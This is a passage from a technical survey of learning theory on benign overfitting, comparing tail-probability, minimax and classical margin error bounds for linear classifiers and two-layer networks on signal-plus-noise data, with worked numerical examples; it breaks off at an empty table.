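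In the first step, each neuron's weight vector moves by a multiple of the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples that activate it. At random initial weights, these examples are a random half of the training set. The differences between the halves average out over many neurons, so every neuron responds to the same number z = Σ yᵢxᵢ·x. Neurons with positive output weights add a multiple of max(0, z), and those with negative output weights subtract the same multiple of max(0, −z). The result is a multiple of z, so the network acts as the averaging classifier. The noise part of this classifier's weight vector fits the training labels, but the signal part nearly vanishes because the examples at μ₁ and −μ₁ have the same label and cancel.

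The cancellation is only partial within a single neuron. If a neuron has a positive output weight and responds to more examples near μ₁ than near −μ₁, each step turns it further towards μ₁, because most examples near μ₁ have label +1. The same examples push a neuron with a negative output weight away from μ₁. Xu and colleagues show that the average projection on μ₁ grows in proportion to the number of steps t for neurons of the first kind. For neurons with negative output weights, it grows only about √(ln n/n) times as fast, after an initial contribution from the first step. Once t is large enough, the neurons with positive output weights dominate the output near ±μ₁, and for the same reason those with negative output weights dominate near ±μ₂.

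In 100 simulated runs, the positive neurons project about equally on μ₁ and μ₂ after one step, and by the tenth step they are much more aligned with ±μ₁. Smaller steps relative to the initial weights delay both fitting the training set and the later improvement. The theorem covers only the first √n steps because the proof works only if the loss ratio stays close to 1, whereas a constant bound on the ratio was enough for two opposite clusters. What happens after that is an open question. With a stronger signal, as in *Random Feature Amplification*, the network can reach low error before it fits the flipped labels.

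### Signal and noise in separate patches

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) models an image as two patches, one holding the signal yμ and the other holding only noise ξ. The network applies each filter, a weight vector, to both patches and adds up the results. The paper proves that a trained network reaches a test error near zero when the signal-to-noise ratio is above a threshold, and fits the training set but generalises poorly when the ratio is below it. Frei and colleagues note that, unlike their own theorem, this result assumes no flipped labels, so the network never has to fit a wrong label, and requires the input dimension to be at least the square of the number of neurons.

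The original model suggests where the threshold should be. For a linear filter w, the outputs on the two patches sum to w·(yμ + ξ), so the calculation for the averaging classifier applies unchanged, and the error becomes small when n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than σ⁴d. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) allows flipped labels and ordinary ReLU filters and finds a threshold of this form. When n‖μ‖⁴ exceeds a large multiple of σ⁴d, the test error exceeds the label-flip rate by at most exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d)). When n‖μ‖⁴ is below a small multiple of σ⁴d, the test error exceeds that rate by at least a constant.

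### Hinge loss and moderate dimension

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is zero once an example has a margin of 1, so the example stops affecting the weights. The results on stationary points do not cover this loss because they require an exponential tail. *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (George, Murray and colleagues, 2023) analyses gradient descent directly for inputs that are a signal plus noise perpendicular to it, again with near-orthogonal data. With a strong signal, the network fits the clean examples but not those with flipped labels, and it predicts well. With an intermediate signal, it fits every example and still predicts well. With a weak signal, it also fits every example, but its test error stays above a constant. The averaging classifier behaves in the same way as the signal grows.

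Karhadkar and colleagues also use the hinge loss but drop near-orthogonality, so that d only has to be a constant multiple of n. They scale the inputs to have length about 1, and a share s of the squared length is signal:

x = √s·y·v + √(1 − s)·ν,

where v is a unit vector and ν is Gaussian noise perpendicular to v with variance 1/d in each direction. Of the n training labels, r are wrong.

The proof bounds the length a weight vector needs to fit the training set. A linear classifier can be written as w = a·v + z, with z perpendicular to v. Choosing a = 1/√s gives every clean example a margin of 1 from the signal alone. The flipped examples then have a margin of −1, so z has to add 2 to the margin of each of these r examples and nothing to the others. When d is a large enough multiple of n, all singular values of the matrix of noise vectors lie between two positive constants, so some z with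 squared length of order r achieves this. The maximum-margin classifier therefore has squared length at most of order 1/s + r. If s is at least of order 1/r, this bound is of order r.

When r is a small enough fraction of n, any classifier that fits the training set with a comparable norm must make substantial use of the signal. Otherwise its z would have to supply the margin on all the clean examples, which takes a squared length of order n, more than a comparable norm allows. The expected margin √s·a is therefore at least a constant, while the noise in a fresh input changes the output by only about √(r/d), so m² is of order d/r.

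For a two-layer leaky ReLU network with slope β, Karhadkar and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches zero hinge loss after finitely many steps. Their proof resembles the one for the perceptron. The final weights have a Frobenius norm of at most C/(β√h) times the norm of the maximum-margin linear classifier, where h is the number of neurons. If r is at most a small multiple of β²n and s is at least of order 1/r, the error on correct labels is at most

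exp(−Cβ²d/r).

The exponent does not contain the signal strength, because the noise has no component along v and the need to fit the wrong labels determines how long z must be. The theorem also covers a different range of signals from the near-orthogonal results. For small s, the ratio ‖μ‖²/σ² is about sd, so assumption A2 requires s to be below about 1/n, while Karhadkar and colleagues require it to be above about 1/r, which is larger than 1/n.

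A second theorem shows that the error is at least 1/8 when s is below a small multiple of β³/d. With n = 1,000, d = 10,000 and r = 100, and ignoring constants, this bound applies to signals below 0.0001, while the guarantee of low error starts at 0.01. Neither theorem covers signals in between. The averaging classifier reaches m = 1 when s is about 1/√(nd), or 0.0003, which suggests that the error is low in much of that gap.

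## How close the tail-probability bound comes to the true error

Training analyses give a lower limit on the expected margin, and the tail-probability bound converts it into an upper limit on the error. That upper limit could be far above the true error. Theorists call a bound of the form exp(−c·m²) tight if the error is also at least c₁·exp(−c₂·m²), where c, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on the number of examples, the dimension or the signal. The upper and lower limits then match up to constants, but a different constant in the exponent can make their values far apart. At m = 4, exp(−m²/2) is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ and exp(−2m²) is about 10⁻¹⁴.

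A bound that matches the true error up to a constant factor in the exponent still shows how the difficulty of the problem scales. If fitted noise makes up most of the weight vector, m² is proportional to n, so an upper bound whose exponent is four times too small requires about four times as many examples as necessary, whatever the dimension.

### The normal tail

For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise, the error on correct labels is exactly Φ(−m), and the tail-probability bound replaces it with exp(−m²/2). To compare them, let p(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π) be the normal density. The derivative of p(t)/t is −(1 + 1/t²)·p(t), so p(m)/m equals the integral of (1 + 1/t²)·p(t) from m to infinity. Over that range the factor 1 + 1/t² lies between 1 and 1 + 1/m², which gives

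p(m)·m/(m² + 1) ≤ Φ(−m) ≤ p(m)/m.

The quotient Φ(−m)/p(m) is called the Mills ratio. Since √(2π) is about 2.5, the bound is between 2.5·m and 2.5·(m + 1/m) times the true error.

| m | True error Φ(−m) | Bound exp(−m²/2) | Bound / true error | m²/2 as a share of ln(1/true error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 60.7% | 3.8 | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13.5% | 5.9 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.1% | 8.2 | 68% |
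| 6 | 1.0·10⁻⁹ | 1.5·10⁻⁸ | 15 | 87% |
| 10 | 7.6·10⁻²⁴ | 1.9·10⁻²² | 25 | 94% |

The ratio of the bound to the true error grows with m, but the ratio of their exponents approaches 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most one in a million requires m = 5.26 under the bound and m = 4.75 under the exact formula.

Published lower limits are often much cruder than the Mills ratio. For linear classifiers, Karhadkar and colleagues use the larger of 1/2 − m/√(2π) and ¼·exp(−6m²/π). The first holds because the normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), and it works well for small m. At m = 3 only the second is positive, and it gives about 9·10⁻⁹, while the true error is about 1.3·10⁻³. It still matches the upper bound under the definition above.

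### A worked example

Return to the second row of the earlier comparison table, with σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 6, d = 10,000, n = 100 and no flipped labels. The averaging classifier has the weight vector w = μ + ζ, where every coordinate of ζ has standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1. The squared length of ζ is a sum of 10,000 terms that average 0.01, so it is about 100, give or take 1.4. The expected margin is μ·w = 36 + μ·ζ, and μ·ζ has a standard deviation of 0.6. Therefore

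‖w‖ ≈ √(36 + 100) ≈ 11.7 and m = μ·w/‖w‖ ≈ 36/11.7 ≈ 3.09.

The error is Φ(−3.09), or about 0.1%, and the bound exp(−m²/2) is about 0.9%. The value of m varies by only about 0.04 from one random training set to another, so the error ranges from roughly 0.09% to 0.12%.

With no flipped labels and σ = 1, the earlier formula for m² becomes

m² = ‖μ‖⁴/(‖μ‖² + d/n) = n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d),

which here is 129,600/13,600 = 9.53. The formula also expresses the looseness of the bound as a number of examples. For exp(−m²/2) to fall to 0.1%, m² must reach 13.8, which takes 173 examples instead of 100.

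The classical bound needs the training margins. Averaged over the training set, yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is w·w = ‖w‖², so the mean normalised training margin is ‖w‖ itself, about 11.7. Substituting it for γ in the classical term for a weight vector of length 1 gives

2B/(γ√n) = 2B/√(n‖μ‖² + d) ≈ 200/117 ≈ 1.7,

where B ≈ 100 is the length of an input. Using the smallest of the 100 training margins, typically about 9.2, raises the term to 2.2. With the mean margin, the term would not fall to 0.1% until n exceeded a billion.

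### Lower bounds for trained classifiers

The averaging classifier is a convenient example, but gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin classifier. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, bound the error of that classifier from both sides, without label flips. For equal noise in every direction, with σ = 1, their upper bound is

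exp(−C′·n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d)).

The exponent is a constant times the averaging classifier's m². The bound requires ‖μ‖ to exceed a constant C, and d to be at least C times the larger of n² and n·√(ln n)·‖μ‖.

The proof shows why the same expression appears. Under these conditions, all training examples lie exactly on the margin, so the maximum-margin classifier is the shortest w for which yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 1 for every i. This w is also the least-squares solution, which has an explicit formula in terms of the inner products between training inputs. The inner products between the noise vectors form a matrix close to d times the identity. Up to a common factor, (μ·w)² is then at least of order n²‖μ‖⁴, the signal contributes at most order n²‖μ‖² to ‖w‖², and the noise contributes at most order nd + n². The common factor is complicated, but it cancels in the ratio (μ·w)²/‖w‖², so Cao and colleagues need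 not estimate it.

Their lower bounds hold for Gaussian noise and cover two regimes:

- **Strong signal.** If n‖μ‖² is at least C(d + n), the signal dominates the weight vector, and the error is at least C″·exp(−C′‖μ‖²).
- **Weak signal.** If d is at least Cn(‖μ‖² + 1), fitted noise dominates the weight vector, and the error is at least C″·exp(−C′n‖μ‖⁴/d).

In both regimes, the exponent matches that of the upper bound up to a constant. The weak-signal result also confirms that the factor n belongs in the exponent, which is only ‖μ‖⁴/d in Chatterji and Long's upper bound.

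In the worked example, n‖μ‖² is 3,600 and d is 10,000, so the example falls between the two regimes unless C is small. It is also at the edge of the theorem's conditions, because d equals n². *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model* (Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen, 2021) weakens the condition under which the maximum-margin and least-squares solutions are the same. It requires d to be at least of order n·ln n and n·√(ln n)·‖μ‖, which are 460 and 1,290 in the example.

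Flipped labels impose a further limit, which Karhadkar and colleagues derive for classifiers that fit every training label. Recall that in their model the signal makes up a share s of the squared input length, the noise is perpendicular to the signal, and r training labels are wrong. For a linear classifier w = a·v + z, the signal pushes every wrongly labelled example to the wrong side by √s·a. The noise part z must overcome this push on all r examples at once. The noise vectors of those examples form a matrix with r rows that can stretch z by a factor of at most about 1 + √(r/d). Adding up the squares over the r examples gives, for any linear classifier that fits the wrong labels,

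m ≤ √(d/r) + 1, approximately.

With d = 10,000 and 2,500 wrong labels, m is at most about 3, so the error on correct labels is at least 0.13%. This limit does not depend on the signal strength, so beyond some point a stronger signal stops helping a classifier that fits the wrong labels.

For a two-layer leaky ReLU network with slope β, trained by gradient descent on the hinge loss, the corresponding lower bound is exp(−C·d/(βr)), where d is the dimension and r is the number of wrong labels. It requires r to be at least of order 1/β + ln(1/δ), n to be at least a multiple of r, and d to be at least a multiple of n. The upper bound in the same paper is exp(−Cβ²d/r). The exponents match in d and r but differ by a factor of β³, which approaches 1 as β does. At β = 0.1, d = 10,000 and r = 100, with both constants set to 1, the exponents are 1 and 1,000, so the upper bound is 37% and the lower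 bound is effectively zero. The result is therefore tight in the dimension and the number of wrong labels, but it leaves the effect of the activation's slope on the error largely undetermined.

Later work separates the error added by fitting wrong labels from the difficulty of the problem itself. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) finds a phase transition in the error bounds for maximum-margin classifiers trained on flipped labels. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) gives one lower bound for all methods and another for methods that interpolate the training data, and shows that early-stopped gradient descent can be optimal.

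### The best any method can do

A classifier's error can be close to its bound because the training method is poor. To rule this out, we need a lower bound on the error that applies to every method. Giraud and Verzelen (2018), in *Partial recovery bounds for clustering with the relaxed K-means*, derive one by choosing the direction of μ uniformly at random over the sphere and finding the classifier with the smallest average error.

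That classifier is the averaging classifier. Let S = Σ yᵢxᵢ and σ = 1. All candidate signals have the same length, so the likelihood of the training data under a candidate μ is proportional to exp(μ·S). Adding a new input x with label +1 changes this to exp(μ·(S + x)), and adding it with label −1 changes it to exp(μ·(S − x)). The average of exp(μ·v) over the sphere depends only on the length of v and increases with it. The label +1 is therefore more likely exactly when S + x is longer than S − x, which happens when S·x > 0.

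In the worked example, no method that starts without information about the direction of μ can have an average error below about 0.1%. A classifier built with knowledge of μ would misclassify about one input in a billion, so nearly all of the error comes from having to learn the signal from 100 examples.

To get a formula, Giraud and Verzelen examine how the averaging classifier fails. Either the noise in the fresh input is large along μ, or it happens to line up with the noise ζ left in the weights. Four times the error is at least the larger of two probabilities, one for each kind of failure. The first is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2‖μ‖/σ. The second is the probability that the inner product of two independent standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions exceeds √n·‖μ‖²/σ². With σ = 1, this gives a minimum error of

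c·exp(−c′·min(‖μ‖², n‖μ‖⁴/d)).

In the example, the second probability is the chance that a normal variable exceeds 3.6 standard deviations, about 0.016%. Dividing by 4 gives a lower limit of 0.004%, about one twenty-fifth of the true error. The earlier expression, m² = n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d), always lies between half of the minimum in the exponent and the whole of it. Here the minimum is 13 and m² is 9.5.

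Frei and colleagues use this result to show that their bound for two-layer networks, η + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)), has the best possible exponent up to a constant. Their assumption A2 requires d to be at least Cn‖μ‖², so n‖μ‖⁴/d is at most ‖μ‖²/C and is the smaller of the two terms. They attribute this step to A3, which concerns the length of the signal, but it follows from A2. When each label flips independently with probability η, the lower bound becomes η plus a term of the same exponential form, so the exponents still match up to a constant.

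Ndaoud (2018), in *Sharp optimal recovery in the two component Gaussian Mixture Model*, also determines the constant in the exponent. The paper studies clustering, where the learner must sort n unlabelled points into the two classes. The lowest achievable error rate is at least c·Φ(−m(1 + ε)), where ε goes to zero as n grows and m is the same expression as before. An efficient algorithm reaches this rate to leading order in the exponent. Minsker and colleagues state the matching result for labelled training data and a fresh input, where the best worst-case error is exp(−m²/2) to leading order.

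Ndaoud's threshold for sorting all n points correctly offers a check. We would expect perfect sorting when the error per point drops below about 1/n. Setting exp(−m²/2) = 1/n and solving for the signal gives, with σ = 1,

‖μ‖² = ln n·(1 + √(1 + 2d/(n·ln n))),

which is exactly Ndaoud's threshold. For large n, perfect sorting is possible above it and impossible below it. A constant other than 1/2 in the exponent would put the threshold in the wrong place. For n = 100 and d = 10,000, the formula gives ‖μ‖ = 5.94, just under the signal in the worked example.

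These limits apply to learners that have no information about the signal's direction. If the whole signal of length 6 sat in a single coordinate, the average of yᵢxᵢ would be about 6 there and about ±0.1 everywhere else. A learner that looked for such a coordinate would find it and reach an error near one in a billion. A fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights, trained by plain gradient descent, cannot exploit such a coordinate. Rotating all the inputs has the same effect as rotating the network's initial first-layer weights, which leaves their distribution unchanged. For Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, the network's average error is therefore the same for every direction of μ, so the 0.1% limit holds for each direction.

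### Unspecified constants

Although the bound's exponent matches that of the true error up to a constant, the bound can be much larger than the error in practice. In the worked example n‖μ‖⁴/d is 13, so the bound of Frei and colleagues is 2·exp(−13/C). This is 55% at C = 10 and vacuous for any C above 19, and their theorem shows only that some sufficiently large C works. The looseness comes from the analysis of training, since the tail inequality itself has the constant 1/2. Estimating the expected margin directly from fresh examples therefore avoids the problem.

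### Noise directions the network ignores

The tail-probability bound multiplies the network's largest sensitivity by the largest noise scale, even when they occur in different directions. Suppose we extend the worked example with one coordinate that has no signal and has noise of standard deviation 10. The averaging classifier gives this coordinate a random weight of typical size 1, so the standard deviation of w·ξ rises from 11.7 to √(136 + 100) = 15.4, and m falls to 2.34. The error grows from 0.1% to about 1%. With σ = 10 and L = ‖w‖, m is 0.31 and the bound on the error is 95%.

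Measuring sensitivity and noise together repairs this. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, write it as ξ = Σ^(1/2)·g, where g has independent standard normal coordinates. The output is then a function of g, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of √(∇fᵀΣ∇f), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a linear classifier this is √(wᵀΣw), and the bound becomes 6.4% in the example, again within the Mills ratio of the truth. Cao and colleagues prove their upper bound in this form, and the general version of their exponent is

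n‖μ‖⁴/(n·μᵀΣμ + ‖Σ‖_F² + n‖Σ‖²), up to a constant.

The term μᵀΣμ is smaller when the signal points in a direction with little noise, which makes the problem easier. The other two terms replace the dimension d with the squared Frobenius norm of Σ and n times its squared spectral norm. For example, if the variance in the k-th direction is k^(−0.75), ‖Σ‖_F² is below 2.7 even in infinitely many dimensions, whereas it would be 10,000 if there were 10,000 directions, each with variance 1.

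Minsker and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same kind for the averaging classifier that holds for any Σ. They also show that, up to constants, no method that does not know Σ can improve on the bound's exponent in the worst case over covariances with a given largest variance and a given value of ‖Σ‖_F²/‖Σ‖². But classifiers that fit the training data exactly can outperform the averaging classifier when a few directions are much noisier than the rest and the signal has little weight in them.

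### Curved boundaries and uneven slopes

Even with equal noise in all directions, the bound can be loose for a nonlinear network. For the earlier XOR network |v₁·x| − |v₂·x| with signals of length 5, the bound is 1.2%, while the true error is 0.04%. Near each centre, the decision boundary is two flat pieces, each 5/√2 = 3.54 from the centre, so the error is about 2Φ(−3.54). The bound uses the expected margin, which is smaller than the margin at the centre because noise along v₂ always lowers the output.

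A more extreme case is a network that uses ReLU layers to compute a threshold minus the largest of the 10,000 noise coordinates. Only one coordinate affects the output at any input, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The largest of 10,000 standard normal variables averages 3.85, so a threshold of 6.85 gives an expected margin of 3 and a bound of 1.1%. The network errs only when some coordinate exceeds 6.85, which happens with probability about 4·10⁻⁸. The output is rarely far from its mean because no single noise direction controls it, but the Lipschitz constant does not reflect this.

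A network may also be steep only where inputs almost never fall. Let u be the coordinate along the signal, and let f(x) = u + 99·max(0, u − 50). The slope is 1 below u = 50 and 100 above it. With ‖μ‖ = 6 and σ = 1, the network predicts the sign of u and errs on about one input in a billion, but L = 100 makes the bound useless. We can fix this by applying the bound to the function u, which equals f below 50, and adding the probability that a new input lies above 50, which is negligible here. The same method works for any network with a moderate Lipschitz constant on a region that contains nearly all inputs, because a function with constant L on a region extends to the whole space with the same constant. The hard part is proving that the constant is small on that region.

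### Deep networks

For deep networks, the bound is loose mainly because it uses the product of spectral norms, which can be a hundred times the true Lipschitz constant and is squared in the exponent. The matching lower bounds above cover only linear classifiers and two-layer networks, and Karhadkar and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) covers deep networks, but its proof relies on the weights staying near their random starting point, where the pattern of active neurons hardly changes.

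One could instead measure the output's standard deviation across fresh inputs from one class. For Gaussian noise, the Poincaré inequality bounds the output's variance by σ² times the average squared length of its gradient, which may be much smaller than L²σ². If the output were normally distributed, the ratio of the expected margin to the measured standard deviation would predict the error well. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's one-sided inequality guarantees only that a ratio of q gives an error of at most 1/(1 + q²), which is 10% at q = 3.

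### Noise with heavy tails

When noise has heavier tails than a normal distribution, the Gaussian form of the bound can fail, as it does for the single Laplace coordinate discussed earlier. The effect on the error depends on how the classifier spreads its weights. Suppose every noise coordinate in the worked example has a Laplace distribution with standard deviation 1, and the whole signal lies in one coordinate. That coordinate has weight 6 and the other 9,999 have weights of about 0.1, so the combined noise from those 9,999 is very nearly normal. The error rises only from 0.10% to about 0.16%, still well below the Gaussian bound of 0.9%.

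Averaging over coordinates does not help if a single random factor multiplies the whole noise vector. If the noise is three times as large on 1% of inputs, m is about 1 on those inputs, and they add 0.15% to the error even with the weights unchanged.

Sub-Gaussian bounds remain valid for some irregular noise but can be very loose. For example, suppose each noise coordinate is 0 with probability 99% and +10 or −10 with probability 0.5% each. Its standard deviation is 1, but the narrowest normal distribution that dominates it in the sub-Gaussian sense has a standard deviation of about 3.1. If the signal is spread evenly over all 10,000 coordinates, the error in the worked example stays close to 0.1%, but the sub-Gaussian bound is 60%.

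For noise with only finitely many moments, guarantees need a stronger signal. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) includes a theorem in which the signal must be longer than a constant times

(l-th moment norm of the noise)·(n/δ)^(1/l)·√tr(Σ),

where l is the number of moments the theorem uses, δ is the failure probability and tr(Σ) is the sum of the noise variances. The factor (n/δ)^(1/l) is what Markov's inequality gives for the largest of n independent draws. With n = 100 and δ = 1%, it is 10 for four moments and 3.2 for eight. For normal noise, the corresponding factor grows only like the square root of ln(n/δ), which is 3.0 here.

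## Limits of classical margin bounds: worst cases and signal-plus-noise counterexamples

Classical margin bounds have matching lower bounds, but these concern the hardest distribution for a given margin. On signal-plus-noise data, a trained classifier's error can be far below what any bound of the classical form guarantees.

### Tight for the hardest distribution

Researchers now know the worst case for linear classifiers up to a constant factor. Let w have length 1, let B be the largest input length, let T be the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ, and write

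N = nγ²/B².

N acts as an effective number of examples. The Rademacher bound derived earlier adds 2/√N to T, and the perceptron's expected error is at most 1/N. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such w and every γ between B/√n and B satisfy

test error ≤ T + C·( √(T·[ln(e/T)/N + ln(e/δ)/n]) + ln(eN)/N + ln(e/δ)/n ).

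If T is a fixed fraction, the square-root term dominates and the bound approaches T at the rate 1/√N. If every training example has a margin above γ, T is 0 and the main term is ln(eN)/N.

Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor published the first bounds of this kind in 1999. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) came close to the final form, but has ln n where the newer bound has ln(e/T). For a million examples and T = 10%, the logarithms are 13.8 and 3.3, so the newer bound's square-root term is about half as large.

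Both proofs project w and the inputs onto k random directions and round the projected w to a grid of about exp(Ck) points, so that the union bound is over the grid instead of all w. Projection and rounding change the margin by more than γ/2 on only a small fraction of inputs, of order exp(−cγ²k/B²). Grønlund and colleagues add this fraction to the bound, so they need k of order (B²/γ²)·ln n. Larsen and Schalburg use the fact that such inputs are about as common among fresh examples as among training examples, so their effects on the two error rates nearly cancel. This lets them take k of order (B²/γ²)·ln(e/T).

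Grønlund and colleagues also prove the matching lower bound. For any N above a constant, any γ below a constant times B and any τ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution with the following property. With at least constant probability, the training set admits a w of length 1 that has T ≤ τ and

test error ≥ T + c·( √(τ·ln(e/τ)/N) + ln(N)/N ).

The following construction shows where the term ln(N)/N comes from. Let the M equally likely inputs be xᵢ = B(e₀ + eᵢ)/√2, where e₀, …, e_M are perpendicular unit vectors, and let every label be +1. Let w be proportional to e₀ minus twice the sum of the vectors eᵢ for K inputs missing from the training set. This w misclassifies those K inputs and gives all the others the same positive margin. With n = 10,000 and M = 1,905, the training set misses about 10 inputs. Taking K = 10 gives N = 122, and w fits the whole training set but errs on 0.52% of new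 inputs. In general the error is about ln(N)/(8N).

No sensible learner would pick this w, since the maximum-margin classifier on the same data predicts +1 everywhere and makes no errors. Grønlund and colleagues therefore prove a second lower bound that applies to every learning algorithm. For each algorithm, there is a distribution for which the error is at least τ + c·(1/N + √(τ/N)) with probability at least 1/100, even though some classifier has margin γ on all but a fraction τ of the training set.

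For τ = 0, we can see why from an example with K + 1 perpendicular inputs of length B, each labelled by a coin flip. K of them have probability 1/n each, and the last has the remaining probability. Some w of length 1 gives all of them a margin of B/√(K+1), so N = n/(K+1). The training set misses each rare input with probability about 37%, and the learner can only guess the labels of the missing inputs. Its average error is about 0.18/N, so the perceptron's guarantee of 1/N is the best possible up to a constant.

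In these constructions the errors come from rare inputs about which the training set contains no information. The lower bounds show that no formula built only from T, N, n and δ can improve on Larsen and Schalburg's by more than a constant factor for all distributions. For a particular distribution, their formula can still be very loose. In the Gaussian example of the previous section, N is about 1.4 and the formula is useless, although the classifier errs on only 0.1% of inputs.

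For networks, Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity, which limits the bounds that can be proved using that quantity but does not show that any network has a large test error. They consider all ReLU networks whose layers' spectral norms multiply to at most r. This class contains every linear function a·x with ‖a‖ ≤ r/2, because a ReLU network can compute a·x as max(0, a·x) − max(0, −a·x). The first and last layers then have spectral norms √2·‖a‖ and √2, and the layers between them copy two numbers and have norm 1, so the product is 2‖a‖ ≤ r. The complexity of the class is therefore at least c·r·‖X‖_F/n.

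This lower bound matches the product of spectral norms in the upper bound but not the correction factor that multiplies it. For five layers of width 1,000 whose weight matrices resemble the identity, that factor is about 11,000, and the lower bound does not show whether it is necessary. The product of the norms cannot be replaced by the norm of the matrices' product, because the network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x| has weight matrices (1, −1)ᵀ and (1, 1), whose product is 0.

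### A data set that the classifier gets entirely wrong

The worst-case results leave room for better bounds on ordinary data. One way to look for them is to apply uniform convergence only to the classifiers that training produces, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this can fail. They studied this question after finding that published bounds for networks trained on handwritten digits can grow with the number of training examples.

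Their linear example is signal-plus-noise data without flipped labels. The signal μ has length 2/√n and lies in a few coordinates. The noise lies in D other coordinates, each with variance 32/D, so every noise vector has squared length close to 32. The learner starts at zero and takes one gradient step that raises all the margins, which gives

w = Σ yᵢxᵢ = nμ + Σ yᵢξᵢ.

This is the averaging classifier again, up to scale. On a fresh input, the signal adds n‖μ‖² = 4 to the margin, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 32·√(n/D). For n = 100 and D = 100,000, that standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies 0.004% of fresh inputs. On a training example, the margin is about 4 + 32 = 36, because w contains a copy of that example's noise.

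Suppose we reverse the noise in each training example, so that ξᵢ becomes −ξᵢ, but keep its signal and label. The copy of ξᵢ in w now lowers the margin to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example in this noise-negated set S′ wrong. Yet S′ has exactly the same distribution as the original training set S, because Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero.

This is enough to make any two-sided uniform convergence bound, meaning one that limits the gap between test error and sample error in both directions, nearly vacuous. Suppose such a bound may fail on a collection of data sets with total probability δ = 1/4. To make it as tight as possible, we consider only the classifiers that the learner produces from the remaining data sets. S and S′ each fall in the excluded collection with probability at most 1/4, so with probability at least 1/2 neither does. For large D, the classifier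 learned from S almost always has test error below some small ε and gets all of S′ wrong, so all these properties hold at once for some S and S′. The bound must hold on this S′, where the gap is at least 1 − ε, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε.

The theorem requires D to be at least of order n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε), and it also holds for the ramp loss with γ up to 1. The classical margin bound illustrates the theorem. In this example, ‖w‖ is 6√n, B is about 5.7 and the training margin is 36, so the term 2RB/(γ√n) is about 1.9 for any number of examples.

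A neural network can behave in the same way without any separate noise coordinates. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons on n points, with n between 4,000 and 65,000. Training stopped when the network classified 99% of them with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved every training point straight in or out to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a data set with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified nearly all of the moved points, even when n was about 60,000.

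Plots of the network's output show that its decision boundary bends around the training points. Moving a training point to the other sphere shifts it by only 0.1, whereas a fresh point is typically about 1.5 from every training point, so the bends rarely affect fresh points. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations near the training data. The evidence for this network is experimental, since nobody has a formula for the weights that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter do derive such a formula for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations.

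### Bounds in one direction only

In both examples, a good classifier performs very badly on a particular sample. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that a guarantee of good accuracy doesn't need to rule this out. It only has to rule out bad classifiers that perform well on the training set. For a single known distribution, such a one-sided bound always exists. If we keep only the classifiers with test error at most ε, the test error can never exceed the sample error by more than ε. That bound is circular, though, because choosing the class requires knowing the test errors.

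Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but argue that existing proof techniques control both directions. They prove that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, also become nearly vacuous in their examples.

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, close most of this gap. They require a bound to work for a family of distributions, since whoever applies it doesn't know the signal in advance. Two distributions with opposite signals are enough for their results. Their linear setting has a signal μ of length 1 and noise perpendicular to it with standard deviation about σ in each direction. The key quantity is

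κ = n/(dσ²),

or n‖μ‖²/(dσ²) for a signal of any length. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, κ is 1/8.

### Signal and memorised noise in one classifier

κ determines which of two unit-length classifiers has the larger training margin. The signal classifier μ gives every example a margin of 1. The noise-memorising classifier b points along Σ yᵢξᵢ and gives each training example a margin of about √(dσ²/n) = 1/√κ. If κ is below 1, b has the larger training margin, although it is unrelated to the signal and misclassifies half of all new inputs.

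The maximum-margin classifier is a mixture of the two. Among the vectors w = αμ + βb with α² + β² = 1, the training margin α + β/√κ is largest when α/β = √κ, where it equals √(1 + 1/κ). On a fresh input the signal part contributes α, while the memorising part contributes only noise with standard deviation βσ. Hence

m = α/(βσ) = √κ/σ, so m² = n/(dσ⁴).

This is n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) for ‖μ‖ = 1. The error is small whenever σ² is well below κ, even if κ is small and most of the weight vector is memorised noise.

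The table gives approximate values for n = 100, d = 10,000 and σ = 1/6, so that κ = 0.36.

| Classifier | Signal part α | Memorising part β | Training margin | Share of maximum | Error on fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
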